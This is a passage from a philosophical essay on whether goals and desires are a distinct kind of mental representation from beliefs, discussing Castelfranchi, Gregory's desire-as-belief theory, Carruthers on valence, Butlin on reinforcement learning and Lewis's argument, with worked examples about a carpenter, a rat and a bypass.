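Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff blocked the argument at step 3 in 1991. In their logic, the worlds that represent the woman's goals can include some that she doesn't believe to be possible, such as one in which her tooth is filled and nothing hurts. If her goal worlds include that one, GOAL(pain) is false, however stubborn she is. Rao and Georgeff still required goals and beliefs to be consistent, so she can't have a goal that she believes to be impossible. But, as da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi explain, they allowed the two to be incomplete relative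 to each other, so she can have a goal without believing that she will achieve it.

### Degrees of wanting a filling

Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi avoid the problem in another way. They give each world two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how plausible the agent finds it and one for how desirable. The degree to which she believes *p* is 1 minus the plausibility of the most plausible world where *p* is false. The degree to which she desires *p* is the desirability of the least desirable world where *p* is true.

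Applied to the dentist, with a desire of strength 1 for a filled tooth and no other desires, the numbers might be these.

| World | Plausibility | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Tooth filled, pain | 1 | 1 |
| Tooth filled, no pain | 0 | 1 |
| Tooth not filled, pain | 1 | 0 |
| Tooth not filled, no pain | 1 | 0 |

The only world that would make "if it is filled, it will hurt" false has a plausibility of 0, so the woman believes this conditional to degree 1. Both worlds with a filled tooth have a desirability of 1, so she desires a filling to degree 1. But one world with pain, where she still has a hole in her tooth, has a desirability of 0, so she desires pain to degree 0, as she should.

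Beliefs and desires here use the same language and the same range of numbers but obey different rules. Someone who believes *A and B* must believe *A* at least as strongly, but can desire *A and B* without desiring *A* at all. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi illustrate this with a researcher who may have to fly to Lisbon to present a paper. He wants a plane ticket together with a hotel room to degree 0.75, but he wants the ticket alone to degree 0, because it would leave him in Lisbon with nowhere to sleep. This is the formal counterpart of Archer's point about the office door.

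The method also has the awkward consequence that a more specific version of a desired state is always at least as desirable, so the woman wants "a filling and pain" just as much as she wants a filling. Giving her a weaker desire to avoid pain doesn't help, because the method gives each world the value of the strongest desire it satisfies, and a filling therefore scores 1 whether or not it hurts. Similarly, the researcher wants to present his paper even if the conference has rejected it. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi defend that as a perfectly legitimate wish, and it may be, but it is harder to defend the view that someone with toothache is indifferent between a painful filling and a painless one.

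Castelfranchi's informal account handles this better. On his 2011 slides, the costs of an action are the goals it frustrates, and an expected result counts as motivating only if the agent needs it to decide to act. The woman doesn't need the pain to decide to go to the dentist, since she would go more cheerfully without it. She believes the pain is coming, has the goal of avoiding it, and has chosen a filling that she expects to frustrate that goal. A logic with a single operator for goals has trouble representing all of this, because what she wants differs from what she has chosen.

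## The view that goals are a different kind of representation

Castelfranchi's critics think that a representation that could serve as a belief does not become a goal just by being used differently. Some argue that people and animals often want things, whereas a belief is always that something is so. Others compare a want to a command, or to a feeling that something is good. Research on learning raises another difficulty, because an animal can find food using a few stored numbers that do not represent the food.

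### Wanting the meat

Thagard (2006), in *Desires Are Not Propositional Attitudes*, holds that people and animals usually desire things or kinds of thing, not states of affairs. Grammar provides some support, since "Andrew desires a beer" makes sense and "Andrew believes a beer" doesn't, but he relies more on psychology. To want *that he eats the meat*, a dog would apparently have to represent himself and his relation to the meat. Most mammals don't recognise themselves in mirrors, and Thagard doubts that they can represent abstract relations such as causation. He concludes that "Animals desire food, not that they should have food", and that the same is usually true of people, whose hunger is probably much like a dog's. Merricks (2009), in *Propositional Attitudes?*, argues that desire never has a proposition as its object, although belief does.

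This would be a serious problem for Castelfranchi, who defines a goal as a representation of a state of the world. Meat isn't a state of the world. If Rover's goal contains only the meat, it also can't have the same content as his belief that he is eating it.

In *Advantages of Propositionalism*, Sinhababu (2015) replies that Rover also wants Lassie. Rover tries to eat the meat and mate with Lassie, never the other way round. If his desires contained only the meat and Lassie, they wouldn't explain why he treats them differently. Jenny wants Johnny Depp as a lover, while Charles, a cannibal, wants him for dinner, and it would be bizarre to say that they want the same thing. Sinhababu concludes that "Jenny desires Johnny Depp" is shorthand, which works because listeners can usually guess the rest.

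Thagard's side could say that Rover has two kinds of desire, a desiring-to-eat for the meat and a desiring-to-mate for Lassie. That predicts his behaviour correctly, but it requires a separate kind of attitude for almost every verb. It also doesn't explain why all these attitudes move us to act, hold our attention and make it pleasant to imagine getting what we want. It is simpler to say that they are all desires and differ in content, especially since we already need contents of this kind for beliefs.

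Timothy Schroeder answered that Thagard's standard for what dogs can represent is too demanding. Sinhababu takes from Schroeder the view that whatever makes Rover try to eat the meat, rather than put it in another dog's mouth, helps make his desire a desire *that he eat it*, so Rover doesn't need an abstract idea of eating. Thagard's argument is also hard to use to separate goals from beliefs, because if Rover can't represent himself as having the meat, he can't believe that he has it either. The argument would then show that dogs have simpler beliefs and simpler goals, and the two could still be alike.

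Grzankowski (2016), a leading critic of Sinhababu, concedes in *Limits of Propositionalism* that treating desire as an attitude to things "may well be a mistake", because a state that motivates people and determines when they are satisfied needs to specify what would satisfy them. He defends this treatment only for liking, loving, fearing and hating. For example, a man who hates gin may stay away from a party because he believes there will be nothing else to drink, and Grzankowski sees no need to treat his hatred as an attitude to some state of affairs.

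That could still matter for goals, since Michelle Montague, whom Sinhababu also criticises, thinks all desires rest on likings. A carpenter who likes oak may come to want to buy some, carve it or just smell it. But her liking looks more like a source of goals than a goal, because it doesn't settle which of these she should do or when she has finished.

### Getting exactly what she asked for

Suppose the carpenter wants the nail to be flush. While she is at lunch, her apprentice spreads filler over the board until the surface comes up to the nail's head. The nail is now flush, but she is annoyed. If she had instead believed that the nail would be flush after lunch, the filler would have made her belief true. So it seems that "the nail is flush" can't be the whole content of her goal, even though it can be the whole content of her belief.

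The natural reply is that the words don't fully describe what she wanted. She may have pictured bare wood around the head, in which case the filler didn't give her what she wanted. She could also have a belief with that more detailed content. Or perhaps she got what she wanted but lost the clean board she also wanted. Grzankowski makes a similar point about the cannibal, who might not be satisfied if he ate Depp covered in wasabi. It is hard to state in full what anyone wants, but this is just as much a problem for people who think desires are for things.

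Conditional desires are harder to deal with. Suppose the carpenter wants a coffee at four, provided she still feels like one. At four she doesn't, but the apprentice brings her one anyway. The coffee doesn't satisfy her desire. Adding the condition to the content of the desire doesn't help, because in standard logic "if I feel like a coffee, I have one" is true whenever she doesn't feel like a coffee. Her desire would then be satisfied if she simply stopped feeling like one.

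In *In What Sense is Desire a Propositional Attitude?*, Lycan compares conditional desires with conditional obligations. Someone who has promised to return a ladder if the owner asks for it neither keeps nor breaks the promise if the owner never asks. Lycan agrees that the content of desire works differently from that of belief in several important ways, but he doesn't think this makes desire non-propositional. In the coffee case, at least, Castelfranchi can explain the difference as a difference in how the representation is used. The carpenter could also believe that she will have a coffee at four, and if she doesn't feel like one, that simply cancels the goal.

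### "Less of this!"

Suppose the carpenter misses the nail and hits her thumb. Philosophers who study pain generally agree that it has a sensory part, which represents where the damage is, and an unpleasant part. The unpleasantness is an example of *valence*, the pleasant or unpleasant side of feelings, moods and emotions. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) describes and criticises imperative theories, according to which the unpleasantness of pain is a command. In one version, the command is "less of this!", where "this" is the sensation. In Barlassina and Hayward's version, it is "less of me!", where "me" is the whole experience, including the command itself. On their view, pleasure has the content "more of me!"

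A person can obey a command or ignore it, but a command can't be true or false. If wants are commands, they differ from beliefs in content as well as use. The theory also explains why pain moves people to act. The carpenter doesn't need a separate desire to be rid of the pain, because the pain is itself a command to get rid of it.

Carruthers replies that valence carries information about what is good or bad for the organism, and has its role because it does. Mammals that have been violently sick often develop a disgust for something they ate beforehand. A person who wakes up vomiting after a chicken salad may be unable to eat chicken for weeks. If a virus made her sick, her disgust is wrong about the chicken, much as a belief could be. So valence at least represents value, and it could also command, like Millikan's two-headed representations, which do both.

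Carruthers also thinks that values are enough to explain how people learn and choose, and that the command "more of me!" adds nothing. Before someone eats an apple, her brain predicts how pleasant it will be. If the apple is more pleasant than predicted, the brain raises the value it stores for apples. When she next chooses what to eat, her brain combines such values with the chances of getting each food and the effort required.

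Two of Carruthers's other arguments are less convincing. He argues that if valence were a command, it should appear near the brain areas that plan movements and keep goals active, but researchers find it mostly in networks that include the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes. However, a command could start in one area and take effect in another. He also points out that people stare at gruesome accidents, when the command "less of this!" should make them look away. A defender of the theory could reply that curiosity is sometimes stronger than the command.

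Carruthers doesn't reject commands altogether. He thinks that a hiker who meets a bear has an urge to get away as well as an unpleasant feeling, and that the urge is a command to act. The brain's rapid assessment of the bear causes both the urge and the feeling.

So some motivational states probably do have imperative content, but it doesn't follow that goals do. "Less of this!" doesn't specify a result, and the carpenter could respond by running her thumb under the cold tap, taking a painkiller or just waiting. To choose the tap, she needs to represent her thumb under cold water and believe that this will help. The pain gives her a reason to form a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Even if her goal for the nail is a command, it is presumably the command that *the nail be flush*, so it includes something she could also believe.

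The theory is also awkward as an account of all motivation. If every decision depended on valence, and valence was always a command about experience, then people would act only to get or avoid experiences. The carpenter would hammer the nail flush only to improve how she feels. She may well enjoy the result, but it seems more natural to say that she cares about the board.

### The look of something good

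The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people associate desire with certain ways of feeling and thinking as well as acting. If Nora wants tea and doesn't get it right away, she typically feels the urge to make some. The Rome group defines a goal only by its role in governing behaviour, so the definition might leave out what is essential to desire.

On one alternative view, to desire something is for it to appear good. Talbot Brewer, whom Sinhababu also argues against, gives the example of a fishing trip that is "lit up" as good by the prospect of a tasty trout, or of wading in a cool mountain stream. Such an appearance differs from a belief, because a third slice of cake may look very good to someone who is sure it will make her ill. It is also more than a mental picture, because after lunch she can picture the cake without wanting to eat it.

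Sinhababu answers that more basic desires explain the glow. The man wants to catch a trout, or to wade in a stream, and fishing is a way to do it. This distinguishes the two desires to fish without treating the glow as part of either. But we can then ask why the trout looks good, and at some point there may be no further desire to explain it.

Carruthers has a more detailed theory, on which desires contain pleasure. *Pleasure and Desire* gives the example of a woman who imagines eating some cake while deciding whether to have it. Brain networks that assign value respond to the image with some degree of pleasure, and this pleasure becomes part of the image. The result is her desire for the cake. He holds that pleasure is an *analogue* representation, one whose level rises and falls with what it represents, like the mercury in a thermometer. Sentences don't represent things this way, so he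 denies that desires are propositional attitudes.

Carruthers's theory almost reverses Castelfranchi's. He thinks that part of a desire is in a special code, but that desires can be correct or incorrect, like beliefs, because they represent how valuable something is. In his view, only intentions and urges have the function of making the world fit them.

Carruthers treats pleasure as an ingredient of desire, but some philosophers would object that desire explains pleasure. Kinakin's *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)* describes a popular theory, defended by Chris Heathwood, that an experience feels good because the person is getting something she wants. If that is right, pleasure can't be an ingredient of desire. Carruthers replies that people take pleasure in finishing a tedious job, but rarely want the pleasure to continue or want to start another job. This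 is a good reply to the view that a pleasure is an experience we want to continue, but it is less clear that it works against the simpler idea that people enjoy finishing because they wanted to finish.

A better reply for Castelfranchi is to accept that desires involve pleasure and point out that other mental states do too. Carruthers himself says that valence attaches to perceptions and memories. For example, someone proofreading an article sees the word "island" and starts thinking about a past holiday in the Caribbean, because the memory is pleasant enough to capture her attention. That memory is a record of how things were, so even if pleasure has an analogue format, goals aren't the only representations that use it. The image of the beach could be the same whether she is remembering the last holiday or wanting another.

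Carruthers also distinguishes desires from goals, and complains that philosophers often confuse them. Castelfranchi would have to agree, since on his account a goal that comes from a foreman's order needn't be pleasant to imagine. He adds that people usually avoid behaving badly because they want to be fair, not because they want to avoid feeling guilty.

Carruthers would probably say that feelings still affect the carpenter's decision, perhaps through the effort of the job or the thought of an angry foreman. He thinks pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all decisions. That may be true, but it explains how people choose between goals more than what goals are.

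### A table with no pellets in it

The challenge from learning is different, because here behaviour may not need any representation of a result. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns from a reward, a number that tells it how well things have just gone but not what it should have done. Patrick Butlin explains a common method, Q-learning, in his article "Machine Learning, Functions and Goals" in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022). The system stores a value, Q(*s*, *a*), for each action *a* in each situation *s*. After acting, it works out an error:

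error = *R* + γ Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward the system has just received, and Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the value of the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The system then moves the old value in the direction of the error.

Suppose a rat learns this way. At a junction, it can go right to a crumb worth 2 or left to a room with a lever. Pressing the lever gets it a pellet worth 10, and walking away gets it nothing. The trip ends when the rat gets either reward or walks away. All the values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the rat corrects each value by half of the error.

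On its first trip, the rat happens to go left and press the lever. Going left brings no reward and leads to a room where every action still has a value of 0, so the error is 0. Pressing brings a reward of 10 when the stored value is 0, so the error is 10 and the value of pressing rises to 5. On the second trip, going left leads to a room where the best action is worth 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of going left rises to 2.25, even though the pellet comes only after the rat presses the lever.

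| Place | Action | Value after trip 1 | Value after trip 2 | Value after many trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Go left | 0 | 2.25 | 9 |
| Junction | Go right | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lever room | Press | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Lever room | Walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column applies once the rat has tried every action often enough for the values to settle. The rat now passes up a crumb it could have at once and goes left for a pellet, a larger reward two steps away. An observer would say it was after the pellet.

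But the table doesn't represent pellets. The rat goes left because 9 is more than 2, and all the numbers would be the same if the lever had produced a drink worth 10 instead. The values rank actions without describing a state that the rat is trying to reach, so if the rat believed there was a pellet in front of it, nothing in the table would match that belief. Castelfranchi's anticipatory classifiers at least include an expected sensation.

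Other systems represent the results of their actions. Butlin describes one called R-Max, which keeps one table of where each action leads and another of how rewarding each situation is, and chooses by looking several steps ahead. A rat that worked like this could represent that pressing the lever produces a pellet, and could stop pressing if it no longer wanted pellets. Experimenters test whether animals act for a represented outcome by checking whether they stop when they no longer want it.

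### Butlin's learners

Butlin argues that systems of both kinds have goals. He begins with Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that learning has to create the link between the thought and the behaviour. On this theory, a bird that learns to peck at red pellets is acting, because it learns to connect an inner state that indicates red pellets with pecking. Butlin objects that the theory would also make AlexNet, a program that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, an agent. AlexNet learned to connect an inner state that indicates pandas with the label "panda", but it isn't pursuing anything.

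Butlin thinks the difference lies in how the systems learn. During training, AlexNet receives the correct label for each image, and its answer doesn't affect which image comes next. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward, and its actions affect the situations it meets next. To do well, it has to learn to act in ways that lead to rewards later, as the rat does by going left. Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value*, and in his view a system needs it to be an agent and to have goals.

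On Butlin's account, whether a system has goals depends on how it learned. Suppose an engineer trained a copy of the rat by telling it the right action in each place. The copy would go left and press the lever just like the original, but it would have no goals, because its learning never depended on the results of its actions. A reinforcement learner that can no longer learn keeps its goals, since its past learning still explains what it does. A language model that has only learned to predict the next word has no goals, because its outputs during that training don't affect what it sees next.

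If Butlin is right, the rat can have a goal without representing a pellet. But he is explaining how a whole system can come to have standards of success. He says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way rather than from habit. In Castelfranchi's terms, getting pellets is closer to an external function of the rat's behaviour than to a goal. So the two theories are compatible, and the table isn't a counterexample to the claim that goals, in Castelfranchi's sense, are representations. It does show that a lot of apparently purposeful behaviour could occur without such goals.

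Some philosophers use the same research to explain desire itself. According to a review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder reasons that a reward is something a person desires, so a theory of how rewards drive learning should also reveal what desire is. The reviewer objects that a "reward" in the ordinary sense involves deserving something, or consciously working for it, which isn't what learning theorists mean. The rat's table illustrates the difference, since the number 10 drives the rat's learning but the rat eats a pellet.

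Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, proposes that to desire something is roughly to have a brain reward system that predicts it will be rewarding. On this theory, the rat would desire the pellet only if its reward system made a prediction about the pellet itself, but the table contains predictions only about actions. So desire can still require a represented outcome, even on a theory that starts from learned values.

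### Felt value and reasoned value

Castelfranchi accepts that beliefs don't fully determine how much a goal matters. In his 2011 slides, he describes a *reason-based* value, which a means inherits from the end it serves. If a woman wants a dry house and believes that new slates will stop the leak, getting new slates matters to her because a dry house does. Someone can argue her out of wanting the slates by showing her that the water is coming in around the chimney.

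Goals can also have a *felt* value, which Castelfranchi calls "not arguable". He refers to Antonio Damasio's somatic markers, bodily feelings that past experience has linked to particular options. A carpenter who once fell off a roof may feel her stomach drop when a customer offers her another roofing job, even if she trusts her new harness. In his 2022 article, Castelfranchi calls the value of a goal "complex and hybrid", because people can weigh both kinds of value in one decision. He also thinks that success can act as a reward and increase our attachment to a goal, even if we don't conclude that the goal was worth it. This resembles what happens in the rat's table, except that the value attaches to a represented goal as well as to an action.

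This seems to concede a point to his critics. If no argument can change a felt value, the value isn't a conclusion from beliefs, and the goal of mending a roof has something that the belief that the roof is mended lacks. Castelfranchi could reply that beliefs also have a strength that doesn't come from reasoning. Each time a man walks safely across his office, his assumption that the floor will hold becomes a little firmer, though he never thinks about it. But the strength of a belief is how far he relies on something being true, while the strength of a felt value is how much he would give up to make it true.

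How much Castelfranchi concedes depends on what a felt value is. It may just be how strongly the picture of a mended roof moves the carpenter towards a decision. If so, it is part of how she uses the picture, and goals can still differ from beliefs only in use. But if Carruthers is right, the drop in her stomach represents the job as bad, and it is mistaken if the harness makes the job perfectly safe. Her attitude to the job then combines a picture of the finished roof with an analogue representation of how good or bad the work would be. Memories can include this kind of analogue representation too, so there is still no format that belongs only to goals. But Castelfranchi's claim that goals and beliefs are one kind of representation with two uses would then apply only to the picture, not to the whole goal.

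## The view that goals are a kind of belief

Castelfranchi thinks that goals and beliefs differ in how the agent uses them. Some theorists reject even this difference and would replace the two boxes with a single belief box, some of whose beliefs move people to act. Philosophers who hold this view usually say that these motivating beliefs are about particular subjects, such as what is good or what a person has reason to do. Neuroscientists who work on *active inference* treat them as predictions. On their account, a carpenter hammers because her brain predicts a flush nail.

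### Believing that there is a reason

Alex Gregory offers the best-developed philosophical version of this view. In *Desire as Belief* (2022), a short summary of his 2021 book of the same name, he defines desiring something as believing that one has a normative reason to bring it about. A *normative reason* is anything that counts in favour of an action, and it needn't be moral or strong. The carpenter may believe she has a reason to get the nail flush because the head would otherwise snag people's sleeves. For Gregory, that belief is her desire for a flush nail, and she needs no separate state of wanting.

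A review of Gregory's *Desire as Belief* in the journal *Mind* explains his view by comparing desire with disbelief. Someone who disbelieves that it is raining believes that it isn't raining, so we don't need to posit a separate attitude of disbelief. Gregory thinks that "desire" also names a belief with a certain kind of content.

Gregory's main motive is to reconcile three plausible claims: judgements about what we have reason to do are beliefs, those judgements can move us to act, and only desires can move us to act. If no belief is a desire, these claims can't all be true. Gregory keeps all three by saying that beliefs about what we have reason to do are desires.

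The theory also explains why people can be argued out of what they want. Gregory's *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* gives the example of asking someone whether they want a spare plane ticket to China. They would answer by thinking about reasons for and against going, such as the sights, the food and the weather.

Gregory's other main argument is that desires make actions rational. If Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan doesn't, it makes sense for Vernon to buy one and not for Jordan, even if both would enjoy it equally. Gregory argues that a mere urge to buy one wouldn't explain this, but a belief that he has a reason to buy one would. The reviewer doubts that desires make actions rational. Suppose a man strongly wants a latte and only weakly wants to spend the same money on food for a homeless person. On Gregory's theory, it is rational for him to buy the latte,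 other things being equal. The reviewer suggests that desires may only make actions intelligible, which is weaker than making them rational.

Gregory's theory conflicts with Castelfranchi's less than it seems to, because the belief and the goal have different contents. For Castelfranchi, the carpenter's goal represents the nail as flush, which is false while she is hammering. For Gregory, she believes that she has a reason to get it flush, which may be true the whole time. This also lets him give a single state both directions of fit, since the belief should match her reasons and the nail should match what she has reason to bring about. But seeing the nail's head 5 mm above the board doesn't contradict her belief. To know when to stop, she still has to compare what she sees with what she believes she has reason to bring about, a flush nail.

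### A smoker, an addict and a vat of paint

The obvious objection is that people often don't want to do what they think they have reason to do. Gregory's example is Sally, who knows that she has very good reasons to give up smoking but keeps smoking. He replies that Sally does want to stop, which is why she finds her situation so frustrating, but she lacks motivation. Desires can produce motivation but don't always, just as beer can make people drunk but doesn't always.

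Sometimes people only seem to deny a desire. Tabatha insists she doesn't want to go to the dentist, then gets into a taxi and says she wants to go to the dentist. Gregory thinks she was first talking about the pain and then about the visit as a whole. Similarly, someone who says "I don't want to give to charity" may mean that she wants not to give, because she has reasons to keep the money. She could still have a conflicting desire to give.

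The reviewer thinks that this treatment doesn't fit other cases. In one, Kunal is exhausted when a friend asks whether he wants to help at a soup kitchen. He says he doesn't much want to but thinks he has most reason to help, and he goes. It sounds as if he is moved by his belief rather than by a desire. Yet if the kitchen had closed early, he might have told his partner that he had wanted to go. The reviewer suggests that "want" has a broad sense, which covers any state that aims at a goal, and a narrower one. In Castelfranchi's terms, Kunal has the goal of helping but does not find it pleasant to imagine.

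The opposite problem is wanting something while seeing little reason for it. Amy, a heroin addict, believes that she has very little reason to take the drug and craves it anyway. Gregory offers several explanations, which may all be true of real addicts. Amy may have a weak desire that moves her far more than it should, or a compulsion that isn't a desire at all. She may also want to avoid withdrawal, which she has good reason to do. He similarly separates the feeling of hunger in the stomach from the desire to eat. Someone on a religious fast can feel hungry without wanting to eat, and people who order dessert often don't feel hungry.

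Each of these replies is reasonable, but together they make the theory rather hard to test. Whenever someone feels a strong pull towards something and sees no reason for it, Gregory can classify the pull as a drive, a feeling or excess motivation.

The reviewer's best counterexample is designed to block these replies. A person who has been working in the hot sun sees a vat of creamy red paint that reminds them of a strawberry smoothie. They know it is paint, that it would taste awful and that they have no reason to drink it, but they still feel strongly drawn to it. The look of the paint attracts them, so this isn't just thirst. If the attraction were a belief, they would have to believe they had a strong reason to drink the paint while being convinced they had none. It seems more natural to say that the paint looks worth drinking, much as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows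 it is straight.

Gregory argues against treating desires as appearances of this sort. A trailer made *Conan the Barbarian* look thrilling, but his friends had told him it was terrible, and he didn't much want to see it. *The King's Speech* looked dull, but he had heard it was fantastic, so he wanted to go. His desires followed his beliefs about the films rather than how they looked. McCormack (2023) replies in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* that Gregory overestimates how well desires respond to evidence, and that a theory of desires as something like perceptions explains the evidence better.

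The example of the two films shows that some desires follow testimony, and the paint example suggests that others don't. Castelfranchi can call both kinds goals because his definition depends on what a representation is for, not how the agent came to have it.

Even if desires can be wrong, they might not be beliefs. In *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, which Gregory (2026) praises in a review, Allan Hazlett argues that desires have accuracy conditions. But perceptions can be accurate or inaccurate too, so showing that desires are a kind of belief would take a further argument.

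### Does a cat have reasons?

A cat can want milk, but it is hard to believe that it has opinions about what it has reason to do. Gregory thinks that a defender of his theory could generously say that cats do have such beliefs. A cat can want milk without knowing that milk comes from mammals, so perhaps it can also believe that it has a reason to drink some with only a minimal grasp of what a reason is. A stricter defender could say that cats have only drives. We say that cats want things, but we also say that a car doesn't want to start, so talking this way doesn't prove that cats have desires. Gregory allows for a mixture, with the generous answer for chimpanzees, the strict one for salmon and no definite answer for some animals in between.

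His book gives a more detailed reply. According to the review, Gregory holds that a state is a belief about reasons if it plays the right part in someone's thinking, for instance by responding to discoveries about means and ends, leading to further beliefs about reasons and tending to produce motivation. Many animals have states that do some of this, but human desires respond to reasoning far more than theirs do. Gregory therefore says that animals have something like desires. He rejects the view that humans have primitive animal desires with reasoning added on top.

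This may be right about people, but it is a serious drawback in a general theory of goals. A hungry rat and a hungry person both look for food and stop when they have eaten enough. If the rat's state only resembles a desire, we still have to explain what it has in common with the person's desire, and that common state would be a good candidate for a goal.

### Lewis and the bypass

David Lewis attacked a simpler theory in two papers, in 1988 and 1996. According to this theory, a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes that it would be good. Let C(*p*) be her *credence* in *p*, which is how confident she is that *p* is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let V(*A*) be how much she desires *A*, on the same scale. The theory then states:

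V(*A*) = C(*A* is good)

For simplicity, Lewis treats goodness as all or nothing.

Suppose Nadia has heard a rumour that the council is building a bypass. Her credence that the rumour is true is 0.5, and so is her credence that a bypass would be good. According to the equation, she desires the bypass to degree 0.5. Lewis's simplest argument then goes as follows.

1. The equation is a rule for all rational people, so it must still hold after Nadia learns something new.
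2. If she learns that the council is building the bypass, her desire for it should equal C(*A* is good | *A*), which is her present credence that it is good *given that* the council is building it.
3. Learning that *A* is true doesn't change how much a rational person values *A*. This assumption is known as *Invariance*.
4. Therefore C(*A* is good | *A*) must equal C(*A* is good). In other words, the two propositions must be independent, so that learning one tells her nothing about the other.
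5. But ordinary learning can make independent propositions dependent.

The last step needs only a remark from a well-informed friend, who tells Nadia, "Either they're building it or they're passing up something good." This amounts to "*A*, or *A* is good", and it rules out only the case in which the council isn't building the bypass and building it wouldn't be good. Nadia follows the standard rule for learning from evidence, so she sets her credence in that case to 0 and increases her credences in the other cases in proportion.

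| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Building it, and it is good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Building it, and it isn't good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Not building it, and it would be good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Not building it, and it wouldn't be good | 0.25 | 0 |

Her credence that the bypass is good has risen from 0.5 to 0.67. Her credence that it is good given that the council is building it is still 0.5, because the remark doesn't help her choose between the first two rows. So the equation now sets her desire at 0.67 but will set it at 0.5 if she sees the diggers arrive tomorrow, which breaks Invariance.

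Nadia can't keep the equation, Invariance and the standard rule for learning all at once, and Lewis gives up the equation. Hájek and Pettit (2004) add in *Desire Beyond Belief* that requiring desire only to be close or proportional to the credence doesn't help, because the gap can be large.

The argument doesn't apply directly to Gregory. According to the review, he measures the strength of a desire by how weighty the person believes the reason to be, not by how sure she is of it. Someone can be certain that she has a trivial reason to buy a scarf. Gregory sets Lewis's objection aside in his article. He would still have to explain how much people should desire something when they are unsure how weighty the reason is.

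### Good for whom?

Price's *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989) replies by changing the equation to V(*A*) = C(*A* is good | *A*). The value Nadia assigns to the bypass should then equal her credence that it is good, given that the council builds it. That credence is 0.5 before her friend's remark, and it stays there after the remark and when the diggers arrive, so the problem disappears.

*Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* (Campbell, 2017) reconstructs Lewis's answer. Lewis rewrote Price's equation as V(*A*) = C(*G* | *A*), where *G* is the proposition that something objectively good happens. If *G* is the same for everyone, two rational people who start with the same credences and see the same evidence must want the same things. Lewis had no quick refutation of that view, but he said he was arguing against a different one, which ties desires to beliefs but still allows equally well-informed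 people to want different things.

Campbell objects that *G* needn't be the same for everyone. "There is a standard of goodness that everyone uses" is a much stronger claim than "everyone uses some standard of goodness". If Price means the weaker claim, Nadia and her neighbour could agree on every fact about traffic and still disagree about whether they want the bypass.

Campbell also argues, more ambitiously, that Lewis's proof fails even against the original equation. Let *H* be the proposition that something good happens. From the equation and Lewis's rules for averaging values, Campbell derives that C(*A* is good) must equal C(*H* | *A*). A credence in "the bypass is good" is then already conditional on the council building it, so learning *A* can't change that credence. On this view, the mistake in the table is to treat "the bypass is good" as an ordinary proposition that can be combined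 freely with the others.

But Lewis argued in 1976 that no ordinary proposition can have a credence that always matches a conditional credence in this way. Campbell replies that this result is controversial, though a defender of the original equation who follows him must also rebut Lewis's argument.

Hájek and Pettit suggest another way to avoid Lewis's conclusion, which is to let the meaning of "good" depend on the speaker's state of mind. Suppose that "the bypass is good" means "I approve of the bypass". When her friend's remark changes Nadia's credences, it may also change which proposition the sentence expresses for her. Lewis's proof assumes that the proposition stays the same, so it no longer applies.

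Lewis anticipated this and thought it too easy. For any degree of desire, one can usually find some proposition that the person believes to the same degree, but that is no reason to call the proposition "*A* is good". Hájek and Pettit reply that some respectable ethical theories already provide independent reasons for picking the proposition. On one such theory, the right action is the one with the greatest expected goodness from the agent's own point of view, so what is right changes when her credences do.

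On this view, if Nadia calls the bypass good and her neighbour denies it, each is reporting their own approval or disapproval, so they don't contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit discuss this problem and answer that people who assume their minds work alike can treat such a difference as a sign that one of them is missing something.

Their reply works against Lewis, but it is less useful to someone who thinks goals are beliefs. If Nadia's belief that the bypass is good is really a belief that she approves of it, her approval seems to be a separate attitude, much like the desire that the theory was supposed to show was a belief.

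### News that is no longer news

Lewis's argument also depends on Invariance, which Bradley and Stefánsson reject in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015). They point out that it conflicts with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. In Jeffrey's theory, V(*A*) is usually understood as how welcome the news of *A* would be. Someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day won't be excited to hear that she will. As her credence in any proposition approaches 1, its desirability approaches the neutral point.

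Lewis defended Invariance by considering possibilities in complete detail, including all the facts about what is good. Each possibility's description includes its value, so changing one's mind about what is good can't affect that value. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a description would have to include a claim about its own goodness. People can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting such self-referential claims.

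Both sides may be right about different kinds of desire. The carpenter stops trying to get the nail flush once she believes it is flush, so one kind of wanting ends with success, as Socrates says in Plato's *Symposium*. But she still prefers a flush nail to a protruding one, and would be annoyed if someone pulled it up again. So invariance is plausible for her preference, but false for her wish for the nail to become flush.

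Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance, but they still think the original equation is false. In their example, you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, who both fall overboard. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good, and just as sure about Bob. The equation gives saving Ann a desirability of 0.9. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, but this would require a credence of 1.8, and a credence can't exceed 1. If you were 95 per cent sure that saving both would be good, the equation implies that you should want to save both only slightly more than you want to save Ann alone.

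The equation fails here because it leaves out how good each outcome is. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes instead that a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its *expected goodness*, which is the sum of each possible amount of goodness multiplied by her credence in it. If each friend's rescue is certain to bring 10 units of goodness, she should desire one rescue to degree 10 and both to degree 20.

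Broome's rule is consistent with decision theory, and he thinks that followers of Hume can accept it as readily as their opponents. That makes it a poor argument for the view that goals are beliefs. A rational person's desires might always match her beliefs about goodness without being those beliefs, just as two separate thermometers in the same room should show the same temperature. Likewise, even if Lewis's argument refutes his equation, it doesn't show that no desire is a belief.

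### Predicting a flush nail

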